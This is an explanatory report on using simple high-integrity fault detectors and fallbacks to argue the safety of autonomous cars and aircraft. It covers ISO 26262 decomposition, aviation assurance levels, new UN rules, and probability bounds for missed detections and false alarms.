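# Fault detectors as the basis of safety arguments for autonomous systems

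## The proposal: a reliable detector instead of a perfect autonomy system

An autonomous car, aircraft or robot depends on software that builds a picture of its surroundings, plans a movement and carries it out many times a second, often with no person ready to step in. Much of that software comes from machine learning, so its behaviour is derived from examples rather than from rules engineers wrote. Nobody has a good way to show by testing or inspection that all of it is safe. One response is to stop trying to show this and instead add a second, far simpler unit that watches the complex software and takes control away when it behaves dangerously or meets a situation its designers did not provide for. The argument that the vehicle is safe is then mostly about the simpler unit.

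In this design, a detector (also called a monitor, checker or guard) watches the complex software, which this report calls the main system. After an alarm, a simpler function called the fallback takes over and typically brings the vehicle to a controlled stop. The design is older than self-driving cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, and explains that it is appealing because only a few parts of the system then need a high degree of trust. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it is still common for learned driving software and traces it to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple verified one.

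Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research set out an influential version of this idea for road vehicles in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). They thought the learning algorithms themselves would remain very hard to certify, but that designers could arrange the rest of the vehicle so that existing software safety methods would suffice.

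### Why testing falls short

A fleet of a million vehicles, each driven for an hour a day, accumulates a million hours of driving daily. If people will accept at most one catastrophic computer failure in the fleet every thousand days or so, the failure rate can be no higher than one per billion hours. Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, give the same figure as a plausible target for autonomous transport in general, and it is close to what aviation has long required of flight-critical computers.

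A test that confirms such a rate has to last longer than a billion hours. If dangerous failures occur randomly and independently at a rate of λ per hour, a test of t hours passes without a failure with probability e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of passing. That gives t ≈ 3/λ, or three billion hours without one catastrophic failure. If a failure occurs, the test has to run longer.

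Koopman and Wagner apply the same formula in their slides to a much easier target, the safety record of New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A tester would need to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car is no worse, and 617 million miles for 99% confidence. They call even these distances optimistic, because real failures may not be independent and the test miles may not be representative.

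Distances of that order are now realistic. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. Road experience can therefore now provide some evidence of whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver, but it provides much weaker evidence about the billion-hour target. Even at an average of ten miles an hour, 270 million miles is 27 million hours, under 3% of a billion. The strength of the testing argument therefore depends on the safety target, and someone who only requires cars to be clearly safer than human drivers needs the detector less than someone who requires aviation's level of safety. But this kind of road experience accumulates only after someone has decided to put the cars on the road.

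In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli examined apparent shortcuts for testing a system to a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies of the system running in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. Another approach is to fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to the debugging record of a real program and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the curve reached the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running tests faster than real time helps a system that receives one input a day, but does little for flight control, which handles ten or more a second, or for driving software, which is in the same position.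 Large-scale simulation avoids the wait, but Koopman and Wagner question in their slides whether simulated driving is accurate enough to count.

### Why rigorous development falls short too

Safety engineers have never relied on testing alone for software of this kind. They also control the development process. In a safety standard, a component's *integrity level* specifies how rigorously it must be developed, based on the harm its failure could cause. The car standard ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest.

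ISO 26262 organises development as a "V", in which requirements lead down through design to code and each level has matching tests on the way back up. Learned software fits this model badly. Koopman and Wagner point out that its training data are in effect its requirements, and nobody knows how to show that the data are complete. Some planning algorithms also pick candidate paths at random, so a test may not give the same result twice. The standard sets the ASIL partly by *controllability*, the chance that a driver can still avert the harm, and there may be no such chance if the passenger is asleep. The main system of a driverless car therefore seems to need the highest ASIL, but there is no accepted way to show that it meets that level.

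A manufacturer must ultimately produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are now a matter of regulation. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the proposal, the safety case must cover the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft relied on this argument instead of a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers therefore have considerable choice about what to base the argument on.

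### The monitor/actuator pair

Koopman and Wagner propose basing the safety argument on the detector. Engineers build the detector to a high ASIL, and it detects when the main system is malfunctioning or has run into a gap in its requirements. The software for normal driving can then stay at a low ASIL. The building block is the *monitor/actuator pair*. "Actuator" here means the module that computes the commands (the main system), not a motor or a brake.

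In each cycle, the main system issues a command, such as a trajectory for the next few seconds. Before the command takes effect, the detector checks whether it stays inside a *safety envelope*, a set of states or actions that engineers have defined as safe. The detector lets through any command inside the envelope, even if a better one exists. If a command fails the check, the detector shuts down both the main system and itself, and the pair outputs nothing.

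A component with this property is *fail-silent*, meaning it delivers either acceptable output or none. Silence is useful because other components can detect a missing steering command with a timer, whereas a wrong command looks much like a right one. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) develop the idea in detail in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent with a provisional filing from January 2016, using the terms "doer" and "checker". Each component expects a new message at regular intervals and may use an old one only briefly. Their design allows the doer to fail in any way, even maliciously.

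According to the patent, the detector is easier to get right than the main system because judging a path is easier than finding one. A planner searches an enormous space of possible movements, often with randomised methods. A checker takes the one proposed path, lays it over a grid map of the ground ahead, simulates the drive cell by cell, and rejects the path if it crosses a cell marked as impassable. An engineer can specify and verify that procedure by ordinary means. The argument depends on an assumption, stated in the patent, that the *world model*, the system's internal picture of which objects are where and how they move, contains every obstacle, since the checker will approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the map.

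The 2016 paper sets two conditions for giving the main system a low ASIL, in addition to ISO 26262's rules for dividing integrity levels. The detector must catch all of the main system's dangerous faults, and the detector's own latent faults, which stay hidden until the broken part is needed, must be found. The second condition is easy to overlook. Something has to keep testing the detector, because a failed detector raises no alarms and looks, from outside, the same as a working one monitoring a main system that is behaving correctly.

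Koopman and Wagner report significant practical success with such monitors, and their example is an over-speed shutdown on APD, an unmanned US Army vehicle. But a speed limit is about the simplest envelope to specify. According to the patent, such monitors had so far worked best on vehicles that a person steers remotely, and it was unclear how best to use them on autonomous planning and control.

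### A learned system under a deductive check

The pair also suits machine learning because its two halves are built by different kinds of reasoning. Learning generalises inductively from the training data, and a case outside that data can overturn the generalisation at any time. The slides include photographs, one of them of a bus, that an image-recognition network misclassifies after a small alteration. Thousands of uneventful miles give little protection against such an error. Engineers build the detector deductively, by deriving a check from a stated safety requirement and writing it as conventional software, and they can trace every line back to the requirement. The two halves therefore have different weaknesses, so a single situation is less likely to make both fail, though it still could. A detector that itself uses machine learning, a *learned monitor*, loses part of this advantage.

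The pairing also changes the consequences of a mistake by the main system. If the detector catches the mistake, the car stops. Passengers are late and the operator loses money, but nobody is hurt. A safety failure has become an availability failure, an interruption of service when somebody wanted it. Koopman and colleagues accept that a vehicle with an unreliable main system will stop, or fall back to a reduced mode, more often than its owner would like.

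Only the mistakes that the detector catches change in this way. *Coverage* is the share of the main system's dangerous failures that the detector catches in time. A dangerous failure that it does not report in time is a *missed detection*. An intervention while the main system was behaving safely is a *false alarm*. Coverage has to be very high for the argument to work. If the main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the target is one accident in a billion hours, the detector may miss no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000.

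### Why a moving car also needs a fallback

For many machines, going silent after a fault is enough. A factory robot that loses power stops where it stands. But a car on a motorway that no longer receives steering commands is in serious danger, and an aircraft is in even more. Such vehicles need to be *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep an adequate level of control after a fault. A driverless car lacks the human driver who used to provide that control.

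Koopman and Wagner propose a fallback that only has to get the car to the roadside or stop it in its lane, not finish the journey. They call this a failover mission in the paper and a "safing mission" in the slides. It takes seconds, whereas an airliner with a comparable problem has to fly on to another airport. The more obvious remedy is a second complete autonomy system, as good as the first and different enough not to share its bugs. That would at least double the cost, and nobody knows how to build even one such system to a high integrity level.

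The short duration makes the fallback easier to build in two ways. Its requirements are simpler, because stopping the vehicle is a far simpler task than driving across a city. It also needs less redundancy, because little time remains for anything else to break. If fallback hardware fails at random once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during a ten-second stop is about one in 3.6 million, compared with about one in 3,300 during a three-hour diversion. This calculation covers only random failures that begin during the stop, not hardware that had already failed unnoticed or a design error that the emergency exposes.

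In the patent, the fallback is a second channel with its own planner and detector. The fallback planner keeps an emergency trajectory ready, and its detector stores the last good one and rechecks it at every time step. If the main channel goes silent, a simple selector switches to the emergency trajectory, and the fallback has a limited time to stop the car. When that time runs out, or if both channels are silent, the selector triggers a last-resort stop, which applies the brakes and cuts the throttle in a car, or perhaps deploys a parachute in an aircraft. The detectors and the selector need a high integrity level, but the planners don't, because a detector checks each of them.

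Every emergency trajectory must end at a standstill. In the patent's example, a car swerves around a fallen tree and returns to its old speed. It may then have no room to brake for a boulder that was beyond the range of its sensors when the swerve began. A trajectory that ends in a stop, within ground the sensors have already covered, avoids this. It offers less protection from moving objects, such as the lorry behind, and some places, such as level crossings, are bad places to stop.

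### Malfunctions and requirements gaps

The detector must recognise two different things. One is a *malfunction*, which is behaviour of the main system that violates a safety requirement, whether the cause is broken hardware, a programming error or something badly learned. For example, if the planner outputs a path through a parked van, which a requirement forbids, a detector can catch the violation by comparing the path with a map that shows the van. Malfunctions can have mundane causes. When Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineers fed autonomous vehicles deliberately corrupted data, the failures they found included mishandling of clocks that jumped backwards, out-of-date sensor data and values that were not numbers. According to Koopman and Wagner, this kind of stress testing commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed.

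A *requirements gap* is a situation for which the main system's requirements specify either no behaviour or the wrong behaviour. For example, a car might be required to stay in its lane and avoid anything that rises above the road surface. When it reaches a dip filled with floodwater, the water is flat and the lane is clear, so the car drives in, with every component working as specified. A detector that rates each patch of ground by the height of the objects on it, which the patent offers as a simple measure for ordinary roads, would also approve the path, because the people who wrote its check also left out flooded dips.

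Gaps are therefore harder to detect than malfunctions, because the rule a detector would check against is missing or mistaken. Developers can partly address this by writing down where the requirements are meant to hold. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the list of conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which the system is designed to work, and a detector can raise the alarm when the vehicle leaves it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* uses guards that look for anomalies suggesting either a failure or operation outside the intended environment. Koopman and Wagner likewise recommend that developers deploy in narrow conditions first and relax them in stages. But a vehicle may meet a flooded dip on a permitted road an hour after the rain has stopped, a hazard inside the ODD that the developers never considered. To catch such hazards, the detector needs either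 a broader definition of danger than the main system has or some way of telling that a situation is unfamiliar.

### What the argument needs

Put together, a safety case that rests on a detector needs six things to be true:

1. The detector catches nearly all of the main system's dangerous failures, including those that come from requirements gaps.
2. It catches them in time, while the fallback can still prevent the harm.
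3. The detector is itself sound, and its hidden faults come to light before anyone depends on it.
4. The detector does not fail together with the main system. A single fault or condition that defeats both, such as a blinded sensor that feeds both, is a *shared cause*.
5. A safe fallback exists wherever an alarm may occur.
6. False alarms are tolerable, both in the danger that an unnecessary stop creates and in the nuisance, which gives operators a reason to loosen the detector's limits.

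Different kinds of evidence apply to different conditions. Safety standards deal mainly with the third and fourth, and probability theory with how the first and fourth combine. A formal proof can establish the second and fifth for a stated model of the world. Experiments measure the first and sixth, usually for one detector on one set of failures. Accident reports and service records come from actual driving and flight, where any of the six conditions may fail.

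## What safety standards let a detector carry

If a good enough detector watches the main system, a safety standard may let the manufacturer develop the main system less rigorously. Engineers call this reduction *credit*. Committees of experienced engineers set the size of the credit based on what had worked on earlier cars and aircraft, not on measured failure rates, so it is best read as expert judgement.

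### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 calls this reduction *ASIL decomposition*. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and give each to a different component. If the components are sufficiently independent, one or both of the new requirements can have a lower level than the original. For ASIL D, the standard permits three splits: C with A, B with B, or D with QM. QM stands for "quality management" and means ordinary good practice, with no safety demands from the standard.

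The notation keeps the original level in brackets, so B(D) marks a component that engineers develop to level B to meet one half of a requirement that started at D. The D remains because some duties stay at that level, including integrating the two halves and meeting the limit on random hardware failures, which for ASIL D is ten per billion hours.

If QM counts as 0, ASIL A as 1, and so on up to 4 for ASIL D, the two parts of every permitted split of ASIL D add up to 4. The sum is useful for keeping track of the splits, but it does not correspond to any measured quantity, because ISO 26262 attaches no failure rate to software at any ASIL.

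A safety argument that rests on a detector uses the most uneven split, with D(D) for the detector and QM(D) for the main system. The standard recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects. The split also appeals to manufacturers because it limits the number of components with high ASILs, which are more expensive to develop (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020, *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*).

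Suppose a car has an ASIL D requirement not to hit obstacles ahead. The planner gets a QM(D) requirement to propose only paths that stay clear of obstacles. The detector gets a D(D) requirement to check that the car can stop before any obstacle on the proposed path, and to brake before it is too late to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with half a second before the brakes act and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 20²/(2 × 6) metres, or about 43 metres. The detector must therefore reject a path into a parked van before the car gets within about 43 metres of it.

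The detector's half has to include the braking because ISO 26262 requires each half to satisfy the original requirement by itself. A detector that only cut off the planner's commands would not satisfy it, since the car would keep rolling towards the van. The fallback and the path to the brakes therefore need ASIL D as well.

It is harder to ensure that the detector knows where the van is. If it reads the same list of obstacles as the planner, from the same perception software, both fail when that software misses the van. The perception software must then meet the whole requirement to report obstacles at ASIL D, and because it is learned, nobody knows how to develop it to that level. Engineers can try splitting this requirement too, perhaps into B(D) for a camera system and B(D) for a separate lidar system. But each system must then be good enough on its own, and even level B is demanding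 for a neural network. In this example, splitting the safety requirement between planner and detector makes the planner much easier to argue for, but perception hardly any easier.

To claim any split, the manufacturer has to show independence through a *dependent failure analysis*. Engineers look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, clock or sensor, or one misunderstanding built into both components. They also look for ways a failure could spread, for instance if the planner can overwrite the detector's memory. If they find such a route and cannot close it, the manufacturer cannot claim the lower level. This kind of analysis is better at finding a shared power supply than at finding how often a camera and a lidar both perform badly in the same fog. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend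 monitors to reduce the trust placed in machine learning, but warn against assuming that failures are independent and want experimental data on the correlation where possible.

The design by Fu and colleagues has several layers of monitors with different integrity ratings. The layer that looks for missed objects, a wrong world model and paths that lead to a collision has a low rating, and it finds many of these errors by comparison with a separate safety channel. The layer that looks for memory corruption, failed processor cores and crashed operating systems has a medium rating. The errors that people worry about most in learned driving software are therefore left to the lower-rated layer. This is only one design, but there is a plain reason for the arrangement: an exact check for a missed cyclist is harder to write than one for a dead processor.

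### Level A monitors and Level C functions

Civil aviation has its own integrity levels, called Development Assurance Levels, from A (the strictest) to E. The main guidance on assigning them is ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE. Its first version, in 1996, already included a function with an active monitor among its standard designs. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the 2010 revision, ARP4754A, developers of a function that needs Level A can build a simple monitor to Level A and the complex function to Level C. If a backup takes over after an alarm, it needs Level A too. The current revision, ARP4754B, dates from December 2023 and still allows an independent architecture to lower a component's level.

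Cars and aircraft therefore have different minimum safety levels for a monitored function, although the arrangement is much the same. The aircraft function behind the monitor must still reach Level C, whereas the planner behind an ASIL D detector in a car may have no safety level at all. Neither document supports its minimum with failure data, though there may be good reasons for the difference.

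Such data would be hard to get. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) write that engineers usually know very little about how much a development practice improves reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much it improved a particular system. They also cite a position paper by certification experts from the Americas and Europe, who doubted that any amount of rigour could give enough confidence in a single complex component and suggested redundancy or simple designs instead. Giving credit for monitors addresses that doubt through the system's architecture. The next section derives a probability bound that could give this credit a firmer basis.

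When an assessor accepts a detector under one of these standards, we learn that its developers followed a process that experienced people consider proportionate to the harm, and that someone looked for shared causes of failure. This is some evidence of safety, particularly for familiar conventional software. But we don't learn what fraction of faults the detector catches, and a detector can meet every process requirement for Level A while checking for the wrong thing.

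For learned functions, Fenn and colleagues doubt that developers can even claim the credit. If the monitor and its backup have to be at Level A, current processes impose three conditions:

1. The learned function reaches at least Level C, and the design has not already taken this credit at a higher level, such as that of the whole aircraft system.
2. The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function, under all operating conditions.
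3. No failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

They think isolation could in principle meet the condition that the monitor survives, but are unsure whether the other conditions can be met. Level C is much easier to reach than Level A, but there is no agreed way to show that a neural network has reached either. Complete detection is also hard to achieve. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and a detector that checks for departures from the operating domain needs a complete definition of that domain, which is hard to write for a perception function. Some inputs inside the domain will also be unexpected, and nobody can specify a check for them in advance.

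### A monitor inside the boundary

Aviation engineers call the wider arrangement *run-time assurance*, and ASTM F3269 is the standard practice for it. Besides the detector, switch and fallback, it includes a trusted component that checks the inputs, and it allows more than one fallback. Fenn and colleagues consider the evidence that this works in aviation compelling, but they worry about what happens when the complex function is a neural network. One of their concerns is where developers set the boundary of that function.

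Conventional code usually prepares a network's inputs, for example by scaling an image or handling missing values, and cleans up its outputs. Some of this work resembles the monitor's own, such as checking that a value is in range. Designers may therefore be tempted to put the monitor in the same package and let it read the inputs after the code has cleaned them.

A package that contains both the monitor and the network needs a single assurance level. If that level is C, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the network it watches, which defeats its purpose. If the level is A, the network must also reach Level A, which the architecture was supposed to avoid. The monitor can also miss faults if it reads images that have already been cleaned. For example, if the preparation code replaces missing camera frames with the last good one, the monitor receives a normal picture of an empty runway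 and cannot detect that the camera failed several seconds ago.

Developers can draw the boundary around the network alone, but then some or all of the surrounding code needs the same level as the monitor. Fenn and colleagues also describe a separate, highly assured function that checks the raw inputs before anything else uses them. Routine work such as normalising the data can then stay inside the boundary at the lower level.

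A monitor's specification can also depend on low-grade evidence. A monitor may have to switch to the backup wherever the network performs badly, and developers usually find those regions while developing the network. So a Level A monitor may enforce a limit that came from less rigorous work, and that limit could be wrong even if the monitor's code is perfect.

### Errors without faults

A more basic objection to using ISO 26262 decomposition for learned software is that such software can cause harm without having the kinds of fault the standard concentrates on. The standard defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, distinguish four sources of dangerous events: random hardware faults, systematic faults such as design errors, performance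 limitations, and situations outside the system, such as a careless driver in another car. ISO 26262 concentrates on the first two. A network that misses a pedestrian against a low sun may have neither kind of fault, because it can miss the pedestrian while running as its developers built it, on working hardware.

ASIL decomposition requires a known requirement and a development process that makes violations rarer at higher levels. It is not clear that either exists for a learned perception function. Developing the network's code to a higher ASIL would improve the code, but would not obviously make the network better at detecting pedestrians.

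In the braking example, the detector rejects a path into the van regardless of why the planner chose it. The split therefore seems defensible for a learned planner, as long as the rule is right and the detector picks up the van. The objection is much stronger for perception errors, which can cause the detector to fail too, and for requirements gaps, where the rule is missing.

Littlewood and Rushby propose partly closing the gaps by taking the monitor's checks directly from the safety case for the whole system. They see little benefit in checking a component against its own requirements, because critical software usually meets those and the mistakes are often in the requirements. Their approach helps when a component's specification is too narrow, but not when the people who wrote the safety case overlooked the same hazard.

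ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise without a fault, from inadequate specifications or inadequate performance. It calls its subject the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then try to reduce both known and undiscovered hazardous scenarios, for example by improving a sensor or narrowing the ODD. A detector can be one of these measures, and Fu and colleagues cite the standard as a reason for a driving system to monitor its own performance limits even when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 has no integrity levels to split between components, so a manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk of the car, detector included, is acceptable.

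ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of both car standards to components that use AI, with guidance on training data, AI errors and building the safety argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose development Koopman led, requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture or a pass mark. Under UL 4600, a safety case can rely on a detector only as far as the supporting argument can justify to an assessor.

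Guidance on autonomous systems from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a professional network, also does not use integrity levels. The working group said the guidance's objectives came mainly from theory and had not been "proven through use" on a whole autonomous system.

### What regulators require

Aviation authorities have so far approached machine learning mostly through guidance. A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European regulator, calls for monitoring whether a learned component's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance holds, and for telling users when they do not. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles for AI safety more than technical requirements. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been drafting a standard for learned components. Fenn and colleagues noted in 2023 that the work until then was mainly about the development process, and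 they wanted more guidance on system architecture, which includes detectors.

The UN forum adopted rules on 24 June 2026 that give road regulators binding text. The rules include Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The drafts relied on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

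The rules describe failures as "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". A proposal to amend GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the three words have no separate meanings and cover any failure in the system's capability to drive within its ODD. Read literally, that definition is broader than ISO 26262's and would include the pedestrian missed against a low sun. But the kinds of problem the proposal lists are warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning signal, and faults within the driving system itself. An error by a network that works as its developers built it does not clearly fit any of these, and a manufacturer could probably argue either that it counts as a failure or that it does not.

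For ODD exits, a further proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would replace "violation" in the guidance with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The UN rule for driver assistance systems, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires the driver to stay in control because such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions. It distinguishes this from automated driving, where the system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without help from a driver. An automated system therefore has to recognise when its ODD has ended, because no driver is watching the road.

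None of this requires a manufacturer to use a separate detector. Under wording proposed in June 2026, the safety case would describe the response to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Either a high-integrity detector with a fallback or two complete driving systems would fit this description. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more specific about the fallback. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if a person who should take over fails to do so, the car must manoeuvre itself into a state of minimal risk.

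The United States takes part through a parallel UN document, a global technical regulation that each country can choose whether to adopt. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft in January. In its reply, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, supported ratification but objected to several clauses. It complained that nobody had defined how to measure whether a system matches a "competent and careful human driver". It also called the requirement that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, partly because things can obscure sensors.

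The Alliance also complained more broadly that regulating a manufacturer's internal process "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The complaint is accurate, although carmakers have an obvious interest in fewer process rules. It applies equally to the integrity levels they have relied on for years.

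## What probability theory says about a monitored system

Aviation guidance lets a Level A monitor watch a Level C function, but it gives no figure for how much safer the pair is than the function alone. Probability theory can supply one under certain conditions, but not simply by multiplying the two failure probabilities. Suppose a reactor has two protection systems, and each fails on one *demand* (an occasion when the system has to act) in 1,000. These figures alone don't establish that both fail together on only one demand in a million.

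### Why the failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently, and experiments with separately written programs have shown that independence cannot be assumed. Littlewood and Rushby explain this with models from the 1980s, in which some demands are harder than others. If one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

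In those models, θA(x) is the chance that a program developed like system A fails on demand x, and θB(x) is the same for system B. The average of θA over all the demands the system will meet is A's overall failure probability. The probability that both fail on a random demand is then

(A's failure probability × B's failure probability) + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. For example, suppose one situation in 100 involves a pedestrian against a low sun, and each of two systems fails in a tenth of those situations and in no others. Each system then fails in one situation in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 1,000,000. But both fail in a hundredth of the low-sun situations, which is one situation in 10,000, or a hundred times that rate.

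Having separate teams build the two systems does not remove the problem, because the same situations can be hard for both. In theory the covariance could be negative, if the situations that were hard for one system were easy for the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system. They also think that measuring the dependence directly would be as hard as testing the whole system, which is the infeasible test engineers were trying to avoid. They quote the statistician William Kruskal's advice, "Do not multiply lightly," which warns against multiplying probabilities without good reason to assume independence.

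### A detector that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby's way around the problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection system one of them had encountered in the early 1990s. Either of two systems could shut the reactor down. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tested its own hardware and managed its own redundancy. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was entirely correct, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired, did much less, and was simple enough that someone might reasonably argue it had no design faults.

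For such a simple system, an assessor can ask how likely it is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will never violate its critical safety properties, even if it has harmless bugs. They account for random hardware failures separately.

Let A be the complex system and B the simple one. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Suppose for now that we know both numbers. The argument has three steps:

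1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A succeeds, or if B is perfect, at least one of them shuts the reactor down.
2. An imperfect B might still work on this particular demand. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that it always fails when A does. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. Once we know pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether A will fail this time. The two events are independent, so their joint probability is pA × pB.

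The pair's failure probability is therefore at most pA × pB. Multiplication is valid here because pB is the probability that B is imperfect, and whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand. An imperfect B may still fail mostly on the hard demands, and step 2 accounts for this by assuming the worst possible effect.

The probability pB is attached to a fixed fact about a design. Its meaning can be explained with a thought experiment that *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) uses for a closely related quantity. An imaginary urn holds every program that comparable teams could have written for this job using the same process. Building the real program is like drawing one from the urn, and pB is the chance of drawing a faulty one. Nobody can repeat the draw thousands of times, so someone has to judge the value of pB.

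### The bound on missed detections

A car's main system drives continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby restate the result for monitored systems in failures per hour. A perfect detector would report every dangerous failure, so a missed detection implies an imperfect detector, and the rest of the argument is the same. They then add a term for shared causes:

rate of missed detections ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

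- FA is the main system's rate of dangerous failure, excluding failures already counted in M1.
- PB1 is the probability that the detector is imperfect in this respect, meaning that there is at least one dangerous failure it would not report.
- M1 is the rate of missed detections caused by mechanisms that the two share, such as a common sensor.

The capital letters stand for an assessor's best estimates after seeing the evidence, because in practice nobody knows the true values.

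Suppose the main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours (FA = 10⁻⁴ per hour), the detector has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect (PB1 = 10⁻³), and shared causes defeat both once in 100 million hours (M1 = 10⁻⁸). The bound on the rate of dangerous failures is then 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 900 times lower than the rate without the detector. If M1 is 10⁻⁶ instead, the bound rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Cutting the detector's probability of imperfection tenfold, to 10⁻⁴, would then lower the bound only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, so the money would be better spent on a separate sensor than on further work on the detector's code.

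The formula also limits how often the main system can fail dangerously. To meet a target of one accident in a billion hours with this main system, PB1 would have to be below 10⁻⁵, even without shared causes. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that credible probabilities of imperfection lie between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. With a detector at the better end of that range, the main system could fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, compared with once in a billion hours without a detector.

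Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to make M1 small. That is plausible for a fuel monitor with its own gauges, but much less plausible for a detector that gets its list of obstacles from the main system. If half of the main system's dangerous failures are caused by obstacles missing from that list, M1 is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and even perfect checking code can only halve the rate of dangerous failures.

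M1 also omits any misunderstanding that the designers of both parts share, though it does cover shared mechanisms. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two protection systems has a separate term for shared misunderstandings. They drop this term for monitored systems because they think checks taken from the safety case differ enough from the main system's software requirements. But the flooded dip may be missing from the safety case too, so a careful assessor would add a rate for requirements gaps.

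### Why false alarms can need the stronger claim

The bound for false alarms has the same form:

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2

- FB2 is the rate at which the detector would raise false alarms if it were imperfect in this respect.
- PB2 is the probability that it is imperfect in this respect.
- M2 is the rate of false alarms caused by mechanisms it shares with the main system.

The false alarm rate does not depend on the main system's failure rate. A missed detection requires both a dangerous failure, which is already rare, and an imperfect detector, whereas a false alarm requires only an imperfect detector. A detector that checks ten commands a second has 36,000 chances an hour to raise a false alarm.

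Suppose an imperfect detector would raise one false alarm an hour. To keep the rate below one in a million hours, PB2 has to be 10⁻⁶, a thousand times smaller than the PB1 in the earlier example. Littlewood and Rushby use the same two values to illustrate the difference. If long, representative tests without a false alarm support an FB2 of 10⁻³, a PB2 of 10⁻³ is enough.

A single false alarm during those tests shows that the detector is imperfect. PB2 is then 1, and the bound is M2 plus the detector's false-alarm rate. A detector that reacts to sensor readings in traffic will probably raise at least one false alarm in testing, so its developers have to measure how often it stops the car unnecessarily and make those stops safe.

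The two bounds combine into one formula for risk:

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

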